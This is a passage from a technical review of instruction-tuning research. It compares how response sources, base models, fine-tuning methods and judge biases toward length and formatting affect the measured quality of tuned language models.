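| Tokens | −5.5 | +5.4 | −1.8 | +10.1 |

The largest gain came from more varied tokens in the responses, and it remained when Li, Li and colleagues held responses to about 500 tokens. This supports the idea that responses matter most. For topics and tags, though, variety in the instructions helped at least as much as variety in the responses. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of instructions and responses, because choosing a varied set of responses also changes which instructions come with them.

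In preliminary comparisons, models tuned on the datasets' original responses also scored significantly lower than models tuned on Nemotron's responses. This agrees with the Alpaca and WildChat results, but it should be read with caution because Nemotron was also the study's usual judge.

### Training on responses without instructions

If nearly all of what a model learns from instruction data comes from the responses, it should learn something useful from them even without the instructions. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* by replacing every instruction $P_i$ in LIMA's data with an empty string. Training therefore raised the probability of each response $R_i$ given the empty string, $p_\theta(R_i \mid \text{empty})$, instead of its probability given the instruction, $p_\theta(R_i \mid P_i)$.

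They then compared this model with one tuned on the complete LIMA pairs, using length-controlled win rates, where 50% means the two were equally good. They also trained models on narrow sets of complete pairs, such as poems with their titles.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| LIMA responses only | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| School mathematics problems and solutions | 23.7 | 30.3 |
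| Titles and poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Requests and Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Dish names and recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Player ratings and chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

Removing the instructions hurt results surprisingly little. Some LIMA responses begin by restating the question, which could have revealed the instruction, but the OLMo result was nearly identical after Hewitt and colleagues removed most of these openings. Instruction-tuning data in OLMo's pretraining is also unlikely to be the explanation, because its developers had not deliberately included any.

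The better explanation is that base models already connect requests with suitable answers. Hewitt and colleagues took two unrelated pairs and checked whether

$$
p_\theta(R \mid P) > p_\theta(R' \mid P),
$$

where *R* is the right response to instruction *P* and *R′* is the response to a different one. Untuned Llama-2-7B passed this test 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than after instruction tuning (77.4%). An untuned model can thus tell which answer fits a request, but it considers other continuations, such as another request, more likely than either answer. Training on responses makes answers in general more likely, and the model can then pick a suitable one.

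The narrow datasets complicate the argument. A model trained only on poems could write a biography or explain how American states got their names, even though none of its training responses looked like that. Hewitt and colleagues got a similar result without training, by adjusting the untuned Llama's token probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules made the model more likely to stop as the response grew longer, discouraged repetition, and raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 particular tokens. The resulting model won 24.4% of comparisons. A basic tendency to follow instructions is therefore weak evidence of any dataset's value. The gap between roughly 24% and 43% is better evidence that good, varied responses contribute something.

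An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, found that instructions still help with precision. They trained four newer base models on responses from Dolly, LIMA and a version of Alpaca with GPT-4's answers. On average across the three datasets, human raters accepted 90% of the answers from Gemma-2-9B trained on responses alone. Models could also learn to refuse unsafe requests from responses alone. But on a test that breaks each request into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of them after training on complete Alpaca pairs and 69% after training on responses alone. When asked for physics questions with keywords in brackets after each one, the response-only model put the brackets before the questions. It also scored lower on GSM8K, at 43.6% compared with 51.0%, though Gemma-2-9B lost little more than a point.

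These experiments show that a model doesn't need most of the pairing between instructions and responses, but not that the instruction source is unimportant. LIMA's responses cover patents, cooking and travel because people asked about those topics, and deleting the questions doesn't change that coverage. The poetry and chess results suggest that training on responses to a narrow set of questions would work less well.

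### Borrowed prompts with a model's own responses

Some developers reuse prompts written by people but generate the responses with the model they are training, or a closely related one, so that they don't rely on a stronger outside model. *SALMON* (2023), an early example of such self-alignment, uses a reward model to score answers against written principles, then trains the language model to favour higher-scoring answers.

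In such a pipeline, the prompts are one of the few parts of the data that still come from outside, so their source could matter more than usual. The fixed-author test by Nguyen and colleagues is similar, since Llama-2-70B-chat wrote the responses for its smaller relative Llama-2-7B. In that test, real users' prompts gave better results than Alpaca's model-written ones. In a limited experiment, Feuer and Hegde found that models also learn better from a related model's responses, which may make up for some of what is lost by giving up a stronger author. Neither experiment included a reward model, so the advantage of users' prompts might shrink or grow when training also rewards better answers.

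## The view that the base model decides what a source can do

Most of the experiments described so far keep one base model and vary the data, so they can't show how much of an assistant's quality comes from the base model, or whether the datasets would rank differently with another base model. Some researchers think the base model has a large effect on both. Like Zhou and colleagues, they assume that tuning mostly brings out what a model has already learned in pretraining.

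Let $S(b,d)$ be the score of base model *b* after tuning on dataset *d*. We can split it into four parts:

$$
S(b,d) = \mu + \beta_b + \delta_d + \gamma_{b,d}
$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score over all combinations, $\beta_b$ is the base model's effect on scores regardless of the dataset, $\delta_d$ is the dataset's effect regardless of the base model, and $\gamma_{b,d}$ is the effect of the particular pairing. Supporters of this view expect $\beta$ to vary more than $\delta$, and some also expect $\gamma$ to be large. If $\gamma$ were always zero, the best dataset for one base model would be the best for all, and developers could safely copy each other's choice of data.

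### One mixture on several base models

Wang and colleagues tuned four base models of about seven billion parameters on their human+GPT mixture. The last column adds AlpacaEval to the five benchmarks with fixed answers.

| Base model | Pretraining tokens | Mean of five | AlpacaEval | Average of six |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 21.4 | 25.9 | 22.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 26.7 | 23.5 | 26.2 |
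| LLaMA 7B | 1.0 trillion | 36.2 | 48.6 | 38.3 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2.0 trillion | 43.4 | 57.3 | 45.7 |

The best and worst base models differed by 23.5 points on the six-test average, and the twelve datasets, all on LLaMA 13B, differed by 21.1, so the two choices look about equally important overall. The base model mattered more on the fixed-answer benchmarks, where base models differed by 22 points and datasets by 15. The data mattered more on AlpacaEval, a chat test, where base models differed by 34 points and datasets on LLaMA 7B by almost 60.

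These ranges depend on which models are included. OPT and Pythia had far less pretraining than the other two base models, which are only about 7 points apart. Wang and colleagues think LLaMA leads probably because it was pretrained on more text, though the four models were also pretrained on different text.

Tuning left the gap between LLaMA and LLaMA-2 almost unchanged. At 7B, LLaMA-2 was ahead by 7.5 points on the five-benchmark mean before tuning and by 7.2 points after. But the gain from tuning depended on model size.

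| Base model | Untuned | Tuned on the mixture | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA 7B | 26.7 | 36.2 | 9.5 |
| LLaMA 13B | 33.6 | 42.9 | 9.3 |
| LLaMA 30B | 47.6 | 52.5 | 4.9 |
| LLaMA 65B | 54.1 | 55.7 | 1.6 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 34.2 | 43.4 | 9.2 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 43.0 | 50.7 | 7.7 |

The untuned 30B model scores higher than the tuned 13B model, and the untuned LLaMA-2 13B matches the tuned LLaMA 13B. Wang and colleagues conclude that tuning does little to improve abilities that are already strong. Their training settings may exaggerate the trend, because for the two largest models they halved the learning rate and cut examples off at 1,024 tokens instead of 2,048. Most of these benchmarks also put solved examples in the prompt, which helps untuned models do the tasks. A user who types a request without examples would notice a much larger benefit from tuning, even at 65B.

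### More than a thousand models under the same conditions

A study of four base models and one mixture can't show whether the best dataset depends on the base model. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) crossed 12 base models with many datasets in 1,070 training runs, of which 1,059 succeeded. The models have roughly seven to nine billion parameters, with four each for English, Chinese and Japanese. The main results cover ten of them, because evaluation conditions were inconsistent for the other two.

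The ten English datasets are Alpaca, LIMA, UltraChat (conversations between two copies of ChatGPT), two programming sets, two mathematics sets, and three parts of FLAN that cover knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Harada and colleagues cut each to 1,000 examples, so the number of examples cannot explain differences between sources. They tested every model on 12 benchmarks for mathematics, programming, knowledge, exam questions and chat.

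Alpaca and UltraChat generally improved scores across the benchmarks. FLAN lowered scores on most tasks, but not on Natural Questions, whose training questions are part of the FLAN set. The mathematics sets mainly helped with mathematics, while the programming set Magicoder helped with a wider range of tasks. When every dataset was as small as LIMA, LIMA had no particular advantage over Alpaca or UltraChat. This is evidence against the value of LIMA's careful selection, but only two of the 12 benchmarks measure chat, which is what Zhou and colleagues designed LIMA for.

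The pattern of gains was broadly similar across base models. When Harada and colleagues pooled the results for all ten, about five principal components explained over 90% of the variance. A principal component is a pattern in which several scores rise and fall together, as scores on two mathematics tests might. This result is less striking than it sounds because there are only 12 benchmarks and several test similar skills.

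Other results depended on the base model. Some base models improved with almost any dataset, while others barely improved. Two datasets could have similar effects on one model and conflicting effects on another. The relationships between benchmarks varied much less from model to model than the relationships between datasets did. Models from the same family, such as Llama 3 and its Chinese and Japanese versions, responded similarly, and the main language of pretraining made little difference.

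Harada and colleagues also mapped 757 of the tuned models by the probabilities they assigned to text from the evaluation tasks. The models grouped almost perfectly by base model and only weakly by dataset. This is partly to be expected, because the tuning was very light compared with pretraining. In their standard setting, ten passes over 1,000 examples amount to about 310 updates. Models trained on 20,000 examples tended to lie farther out on the map but were not consistently more accurate. The map also doesn't measure usefulness, since two models can lie close together and still differ in how well they chat.

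### Why expected text might teach better

To find out which datasets help most, Harada and colleagues measured how expected each one was to each base model before tuning. The usual measure is perplexity:

$$
\mathrm{PPL}(R \mid P) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p_\theta\left(r_j \mid P,\, r_1,\dots,r_{j-1}\right)\right)
$$

where *N* is the number of tokens in the response *R* to the instruction *P*. The expression in brackets is the loss on that response. In the earlier translation example, the loss on "Le chien court" was 0.34. The perplexity is $e^{0.34}$, or about 1.4, as if the model were choosing between 1.4 equally likely words at each step. Suppose the training response is instead "Le toutou court", which uses a childish word for a dog, and the model gives its three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.6. One unexpected word raises the perplexity to 6.9.

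For many of the models and tasks, datasets with lower perplexity produced larger gains. Perplexity predicted the gains better than example length, which correlated modestly with them. Similarity in meaning between a dataset and a benchmark had almost no correlation with the gains (0.11, not statistically significant). Harada and colleagues suggest that a model makes better use of text when it has little to learn or unlearn to produce it.

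The evidence for this explanation is limited because there are only ten datasets to compare for each base model, and these differ in many other ways. For example, FLAN's bare answers may be both hard to predict and bad for performance without one causing the other. Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so values for different base models are not strictly comparable.

### Choosing responses to fit the base model

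A better test keeps the instructions fixed and varies only how expected the responses are. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, do this with a method called GRAPE. It collects several responses to each instruction $x_i$ from different models and keeps the one that the base model finds most likely:

$$
y_i^{*} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{R}_i}\; p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x_i)
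$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_i$ is the set of candidate responses and $\theta_0$ is the base model's weights. The method needs no extra training because the base model only processes each candidate once.

The first experiment used about 80,800 instructions in mathematics, programming and logic. Six models wrote new responses, and Zhang and colleagues filtered out those with invalid answers. The table gives averages over nine tests.

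| Base model | Original responses | Llama-3.1-405B's responses | Three times as many, chosen at random | GRAPE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

On all four base models, GRAPE's selection beat the responses of the strongest model in the pool by 2.7 to 13.8 points. It also beat a training set three times as large. The gain over Qwen's original responses is probably too high, because two of the nine scores behind the 45.1 are identical to those of Llama-3.2-3B and look like a copying error.

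In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 350,400 instructions that each have at least two responses in the training data of Tülu 3 and the related OLMo 2. The averages cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and chat. The published table labels the least likely responses "Highest", apparently by mistake.

| Base model | Least likely response | Random response | Most likely response | All responses |
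|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 34.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5 | 28.1 | 31.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6 | 46.1 | 48.6 | 44.8 |

The scores rise with likelihood on every base model, and training on only the most likely responses works better than training on all of them. Choosing among ten responses also helped when Qwen2.5-72B wrote them all. GRAPE's selection from these gave Mistral-7B a length-controlled win rate of 28.1%, compared with 25.8% for an existing set of Qwen's responses.

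These results show that likely responses are good training data, but not that they have to be likely under the particular base model being tuned. Llama, Mistral and Qwen probably all assign high probability to a clear, conventional answer. Separating the two explanations would require tuning Mistral on the responses selected for Qwen, and the main experiments don't include such a swap.

Data that fits the base model closely can still give worse results. Zhang and colleagues trained base models on responses written by an already tuned copy of the same model, which should fit closely. The average scores fell from 32.7 to 28.4 for Mistral-7B and from 36.8 to 29.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. They attribute the drop to the lack of variety in such responses.

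### Which response author suits which base model

*Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, by Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), comes closer to the missing swap. They had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions and tuned five base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on the answers. Each score below is the average of two chat win rates, one from the length-controlled AlpacaEval and one from Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. Each column heading is the instruction-tuned model that wrote the answers.

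| Base model | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.9 | 10.9 | 6.7 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.7 | 16.6 | 19.8 | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.2 | 10.8 | 6.2 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | 10.5 | 13.6 | 8.7 | 15.0 |

The pairing of base model and response source clearly matters. Replacing Gemma-2-2B's responses with Qwen2.5-3B's lowers the Gemma base model's score by 6.2 points and raises the Qwen base model's by 9.1. Each base model learned best from its own instruction-tuned version, even though much larger models were available as sources. When Xu and colleagues repeated the training with four random samples of 80,000 instructions, scores ranged only from 12.5 to 13.4, so chance is unlikely to explain effects this large.

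This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that learning from a tuned copy of itself harmed a model. The results probably differ because the tuned copies got their skills from different sources. Google and Alibaba had put Gemma and Qwen through their own extensive post-training, so responses from those models could pass on some of what they had learned from it. The copies in the GRAPE study had learned from much the same material as the models they were meant to teach.

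Apart from these family ties, the ranking of authors was fairly stable. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-72B were near the top for every base model. A larger author was often no better than a smaller one from the same family, which agrees with Feuer and Hegde's results. Xu and colleagues explain this by compatibility, comparing a large model's answers to a college textbook given to primary school pupils. To predict the best author without any tuning, they combine quality and fit in one number:

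$$
\mathrm{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}
$$

where *r* is the average score that a reward model gives the responses, *L* is their average loss under the base model, and *β*, which has nothing to do with the base-model effect above, sets how heavily poor fit counts.

They compared the predicted rankings with the actual ones using a rank correlation, which equals 1 when the order is identical. Rankings based on the base model's perplexity alone had an average correlation of only 0.43, and for Qwen2.5-3B the correlation was slightly negative. Rankings based on the reward model's score alone averaged 0.87, and adjusting the score for fit raised this to 0.89. With a weaker reward model, the adjustment lowered the average slightly, from 0.804 to 0.798. Response quality was therefore much more informative than perplexity for choosing between sources. Perplexity may be more useful for choosing between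 correct answers to the same question, as GRAPE does.

### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

What a dataset does to a base model also depends on the training method. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. It replaces a weight matrix *W* with

$$
W' = W + BA,
$$

where *B* has only *r* columns and *A* only *r* rows. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and *r* = 8, the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. It therefore has less room to move the model away from its base.

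In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on several datasets. GPT-4 Turbo rated the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy. The table shows the average ratings for answers to requests for information.

| Base model | Method | Dolly | LIMA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-2 7B | Adapter | 2.73 | 2.78 | 3.21 |
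| LLaMA-2 7B | Full | 2.32 | 2.48 | 2.15 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | Adapter | 2.80 | 2.97 | 3.29 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | Full | 2.50 | 2.32 | 2.14 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | Adapter | 3.59 | 3.54 | 3.99 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | Full | 2.53 | 2.49 | 3.14 |
| Mistral-7B | Adapter | 2.99 | 3.01 | 4.09 |
| Mistral-7B | Full | 1.19 | 1.54 | 1.22 |

Adapters did better than full fine-tuning in all 12 comparisons, and the method changed the ranking of the datasets. Alpaca was the best dataset for every base model when adapters were used, but the worst for LLaMA-2 7B and 13B under full fine-tuning.

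Ghosh and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning damages a model's knowledge, but their learning rate is a simpler explanation for much of the gap between full fine-tuning and adapters. They used 5e-5 for both methods, which is two and a half times what Wang and colleagues used for full fine-tuning at these sizes and five times what Harada and colleagues used. At 5e-5, the fully tuned Mistral scored close to the minimum of 1, which suggests that training broke the model. Harada and colleagues chose the settings for each method separately, after trying 96 combinations on Llama 3, and found that the two methods gave nearly the same results. Full fine-tuning was better at mathematics, and adapters were slightly better at open-ended questions.

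The study's examples still show how a source can make a base model's answers worse. LLaMA-2 7B, fully tuned on Dolly, answered a question about what causes the northern lights with a list of places to see them, taken from a Dolly example. Human evaluators traced 87% of 1,000 false or unhelpful phrases from fully tuned models to related examples in the training data, compared with 13.9% of 500 such phrases from models with adapters.

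LIMA caused a different problem, because its long, detailed answers taught the model to keep writing after it had run out of facts. For example, a model tuned on LIMA correctly named Superman's creators and then went on to describe film adaptations. When it did not know enough about a subject, it filled the extra length with made-up details. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten LIMA's responses, and human evaluators found fewer made-up details in answers from a model tuned on the shortened versions. The right amount of detail in training responses therefore depends partly on how much the base model knows.

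### Swapping datasets to find the origin of biases

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) examines whether cognitive biases in language models come from the base model or the dataset. These biases are systematic errors of judgement that language models share with people. For example, a model with a framing bias may choose a treatment with a 90% survival rate over one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two rates mean the same thing.

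They measured 32 biases by comparing a model's answers to neutral prompts with its answers to prompts that contain a misleading element. For example, they might ask what share of a budget to allocate, and in the misleading version first ask whether the share should exceed 74%. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no systematic effect.

Itzhak and colleagues tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets, Tülu 2 and a sample of FLAN. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds. Developers had originally tuned OLMo on Tülu 2 and T5 on FLAN, with opposite results for some biases. On one version of a test for the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is, the original tuned OLMo scored −0.32 and the original tuned T5 scored 0.50.

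Most tuned models kept the direction associated with their base model, even after training on the other model's dataset. To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point and measured the distances between models.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Dataset | 1.24 | 1.28 |
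| Random labels | 1.25 | 1.27 |

Grouping by base model separates the points better than grouping by dataset, which does little better than random labels. The groups still overlap a lot. When the researchers used scores for thousands of individual scenarios, the dataset also had a statistically significant but smaller effect. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama-2 and Mistral that other developers fully fine-tuned on Tülu 2 or ShareGPT, so it doesn't depend on the adapters used in the main experiment.

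The title's claim that biases are planted in pretraining goes a little further than the evidence. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining data, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences. The untuned models also scored close to zero on the belief test (0.04 and −0.03), so tuning was necessary for the opposite biases to appear, though the base model largely determined their direction.

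### What a developer can still change

Researchers who emphasize data can accept most of these results, but they reply that many developers have to work with a given base model because of its licence, its languages or the hardware they can afford. For these developers, $\beta_b$ is constant, and only the data can still improve the score.

The same base model can perform very differently depending on its instruction data. Xu and colleagues kept the instructions fixed and found that changing the source of the responses raised Qwen2.5-3B's chat score from 2.3 to 19.8. GRAPE's gains of several points also came entirely from choosing different responses. For chat, data can outweigh even a large difference in model size. LLaMA 7B tuned on ShareGPT won 62.4% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, slightly more than the 61.8% won by LLaMA 65B tuned on the human+GPT mixture.

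The reply is weaker for benchmarks and strong base models. Wang and colleagues tuned LLaMA 13B and 65B on ShareGPT, the human mixture and the human+GPT mixture. The gap between the best and worst mean scores on the five benchmarks was 6.6 points at 13B and 2.9 at 65B. But a poorly matched source could still do serious damage to the larger model. Tuning on ShareGPT lowered its TyDiQA score from 56.8 to 31.6, while the human mixture raised it slightly, to 58.3.

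## Whether measured chat quality reflects ability or length and style

The largest differences between instruction sources are in win rates. With LLaMA 13B, the best and worst of the twelve datasets from 2023 are 67 points apart on AlpacaEval but only 15 points apart on the mean of the five benchmarks with fixed answers. A win rate records only how often a judge preferred one model's answers to another's. The judge may have preferred them because they were more accurate or complete, or just because they were longer or better laid out.

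### Win rates and the number of different words

Wang and colleagues counted the unique tokens in each model's responses, so a repeated word counts once. Across the 13B models, the average count had a correlation of 0.96 with GPT-4's win rates, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. They then built a dummy judge that always picks the response with more unique tokens. Across all their models, the dummy judge's win rates were generally higher than GPT-4's but accounted for 91% of the variation in them.

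This does not prove that GPT-4 only counts words, because both figures compare averages. Suppose GPT-4 picks a model's answers on prompts 1 to 6 out of ten, and the dummy judge picks them on prompts 5 to 10. The model's win rate is 60% with either judge, but the judges agree only on prompts 5 and 6.

In some of the datasets with long responses, more capable people or models also wrote those responses, and very short answers are often worse. A model that learned from FLAN V2 to reply in a few words will fail at writing a cover letter, even if the judge has no preference about length. Nine of the fourteen tuned 13B models won less than 22% of their comparisons and four won more than 56%, so the correlation mostly reflects the gap between these two groups. It is weaker evidence about how the models rank within each group.

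### What human raters found acceptable

Wang and colleagues also recruited 18 researchers and students to judge answers to 332 prompts. The raters first decided whether each response was acceptable, meaning that it answered the request without significant errors or repetition. They then chose the more helpful of two responses. On a subset that two people rated, agreement was 0.84 for acceptability and 0.72 for preference, counting half an agreement when only one of them called a tie.

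All three comparisons involved Tülu 65B, the largest model tuned on the human+GPT mixture. Human raters preferred ChatGPT to Tülu 65B, but preferred Tülu 65B to Tülu 7B and to a 65B model tuned on the human mixture alone. Adding distilled data therefore improved the answers according to human raters as well as the AI judge. However, people may also favor longer answers, as the judge does.

GPT-4 and the human raters disagreed about a small model trained with distilled data and a large one trained without it. GPT-4 gave Tülu 7B a win rate of 48.6% and the 65B human-mixture model 43.4%, but the raters found the 65B model's responses acceptable more often. The raters never compared the two models directly, so we don't know which they would have preferred, and a plain answer can be acceptable but still lose to a fuller one. The gap in win rates is also only about two standard errors, and the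 two evaluations used different sets of prompts. Even so, a developer who wanted few unacceptable answers would choose the 65B model despite its lower win rate.

### Test prompts that resemble the training data

AlpacaEval's prompts overlap with two of the training sources, OpenAssistant and Self-Instruct, which could also distort win rates. Overlap alone does not guarantee a high win rate, since the 13B model tuned on Self-Instruct won only 5.0% of its comparisons.

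We can put a limit on how much the overlap helped OpenAssistant. Suppose the 13B model tuned on it won all 188 of the OpenAssistant prompts. Its overall win rate of 58.1% would then imply a win rate on the other 617 prompts of

$$
\frac{0.581 \times 805 - 188}{617} \approx 45\%.
$$

The Alpaca model won 21.9% overall. Even if it lost on all 188 OpenAssistant prompts, it won on at most 29% of the others. The overlap therefore can't explain OpenAssistant's lead over Alpaca, but it could easily change a five-point gap like the one between OpenAssistant and GPT4-Alpaca.

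The human evaluation has a similar weakness, because 252 of its 332 prompts come from the Self-Instruct test set. None of the evaluated models were trained on Self-Instruct, but Tülu's mixture includes GPT4-Alpaca, whose instructions came from a simplified version of the Self-Instruct procedure. This may have given Tülu a small advantage over the model tuned on human data.

### Imitating ChatGPT's style

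In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) argued that highly rated open models had copied ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. Many developers that year had taken the high ratings as a sign that these models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT. The researchers trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Their main dataset, ShareGPT-Mix, combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers.

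About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better. Adding more training data soon stopped improving the ratings, but using a larger base model kept improving them. Training on ShareGPT-Mix did not improve scores on MMLU, HumanEval or Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, and sometimes lowered them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

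| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ShareGPT-Mix | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that imitation can transfer a narrow skill but not ChatGPT's broad knowledge. The scoring may exaggerate this contrast. An answer counts only if it matches the reference exactly, so a chatty sentence can fail even when it contains the right name. The model learned to give short answers from the 6,000 special examples, because the prompt that produced them asked for just a few words. Part of the difference between 10 and 22 may therefore reflect the form of the answers.

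The evidence that the models copied style is more direct. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, untuned LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for a model trained on 150 million tokens and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The correlation between the length of the model's answers and ChatGPT's rose from −0.11 for untuned LLaMA to 0.62 for the trained model. In one example, the trained model compared two machine-learning algorithms in ChatGPT's manner, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got the content completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise could easily miss such errors.

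Wang and colleagues agreed that models trained on existing datasets fall short of the best commercial models, but argued that the large differences between datasets show how much imitation can achieve when the data covers a wide range of skills. Their results support this only partly. Training on ShareGPT raised LLaMA 13B's MMLU score by 7.0 points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but by only 1.3 points with five examples, the set-up Gudibande and colleagues used. Much of the larger gain therefore probably came from interpreting the questions better. Results on school mathematics, which Gudibande and colleagues did not test, support the argument better. ShareGPT raised GSM scores by 12.5 points at 13B and by 9 points at 65B, though it brought no gain at 7B.

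### Selecting the longest responses

If judges favour length, training on long responses is an easy way to win comparisons. Zhao and colleagues found that a model tuned on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses beat one tuned on all 52,000. In one test of whether length explained the result, they prevented the full-Alpaca model from ending an answer before 150 tokens, which made its answers about as long as the other model's. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 still preferred the model tuned on long responses. This test puts the full-Alpaca model at a disadvantage, because a model forced to continue past its natural stopping point may ramble.

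In a fairer comparison using Mistral-7B, asking the full-Alpaca model for a certain number of paragraphs brought its answers to an average of 197 tokens, compared with 184 for the model tuned on long responses. Both judges again preferred the model tuned on long responses. Zhao and colleagues also asked people to compare Llama-2-7B models while ignoring length, and the model tuned on long responses won 71.0% of 425 judgements against full Alpaca.

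These results make it unlikely that length alone explains the preference, but they don't rule out other features of style. GPT-3.5 then reviewed and rewrote the 1,000 responses, following a prompt that suggested adding bullet points, among other improvements. Training on the rewritten responses raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 3.2% to 6.0%, while the model's answers became slightly shorter. Weaker models have much lower win rates on this later version of AlpacaEval because it compares them with GPT-4 Turbo. The gain could come from better content, better layout or both.

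GPT-4 preferred the answers of the model trained on the longest Alpaca responses to those of the model trained on LIMA's data, but the LIMA model averaged higher on four fixed-answer tests of knowledge and reasoning. Untuned Llama-2-7B averaged 53.1% on these tests. Training on the longest Alpaca responses added about one point, and training on LIMA's data added 2.8.

### Adjusting win rates for length

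Matching the lengths of two models' answers takes special prompts or settings. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, correct for length afterwards with a statistical model. For each prompt *x*, it predicts the probability that the judge prefers the tested model *m* to the reference:

$$
P_x = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta_x}{s}\right) + \psi_m \gamma_x\right)
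$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first term, $\theta_m$, is the general quality of the tested model. The second depends on $\Delta_x$, how much longer the model's response is than the reference response, divided by the standard deviation *s* of these differences. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length matters less. In the third term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt and $\psi_m$ is how strongly difficulty affects this model. Fitting the formula to the judge's actual choices, then setting $\Delta_x$ to zero and averaging the predictions over all prompts, gives an estimate of the win rate if both models' responses were equally long.

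Suppose the first and third terms add up to −0.4 on a prompt, $\phi_m$ is 0.6, and the response is one standard deviation longer than the reference. The length term is then 0.6 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.46, which raises the predicted probability of winning from 40% to 51%.

The correction makes the score much harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues asked a GPT-4 model to be concise or detailed, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also changed the rankings on the March 2024 leaderboard. A GPT-4 version from June 2023 rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. An open model based on Mistral, whose answers were more than twice as long, fell eight places as its win rate went from 34.9% to 30.0%.

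Length control raised the score's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the new score is closer to people's preferences, but not that it measures accuracy, because users can also reward an appealing style. The correction is least reliable for the most unusual data sources. For example, a model tuned on FLAN V2 writes very few long answers, so the formula has to extrapolate to estimate how the judge would rate them.

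### Formatting and tone

Answers of the same length can still differ in headings, bold text and tone. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered a model's answers to the Arena-Hard requests and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Adding one significant factual error to each answer lowered the score by 13%. Making the answers as concise as possible lowered it by 63%, and giving them an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. Users might well dislike sarcasm, but few would rate a concise answer below one with a significant factual error.

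They also asked four judges to rate style, correctness and three other qualities separately. Across models, the overall verdict correlated with the style rating at 0.999, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. This is weaker evidence than the results from the altered answers, because a judge that prefers an answer overall may rate its style highly for that reason.

More recent judges still favour formatting. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in Markdown, which adds headings, bold text and lists. The style score in the table is the share of pairs where the judge preferred Markdown minus the share where it preferred prose. The length score is calculated the same way, with longer and shorter versions of an answer in place of Markdown and prose. An unbiased judge would score 0 on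 both.

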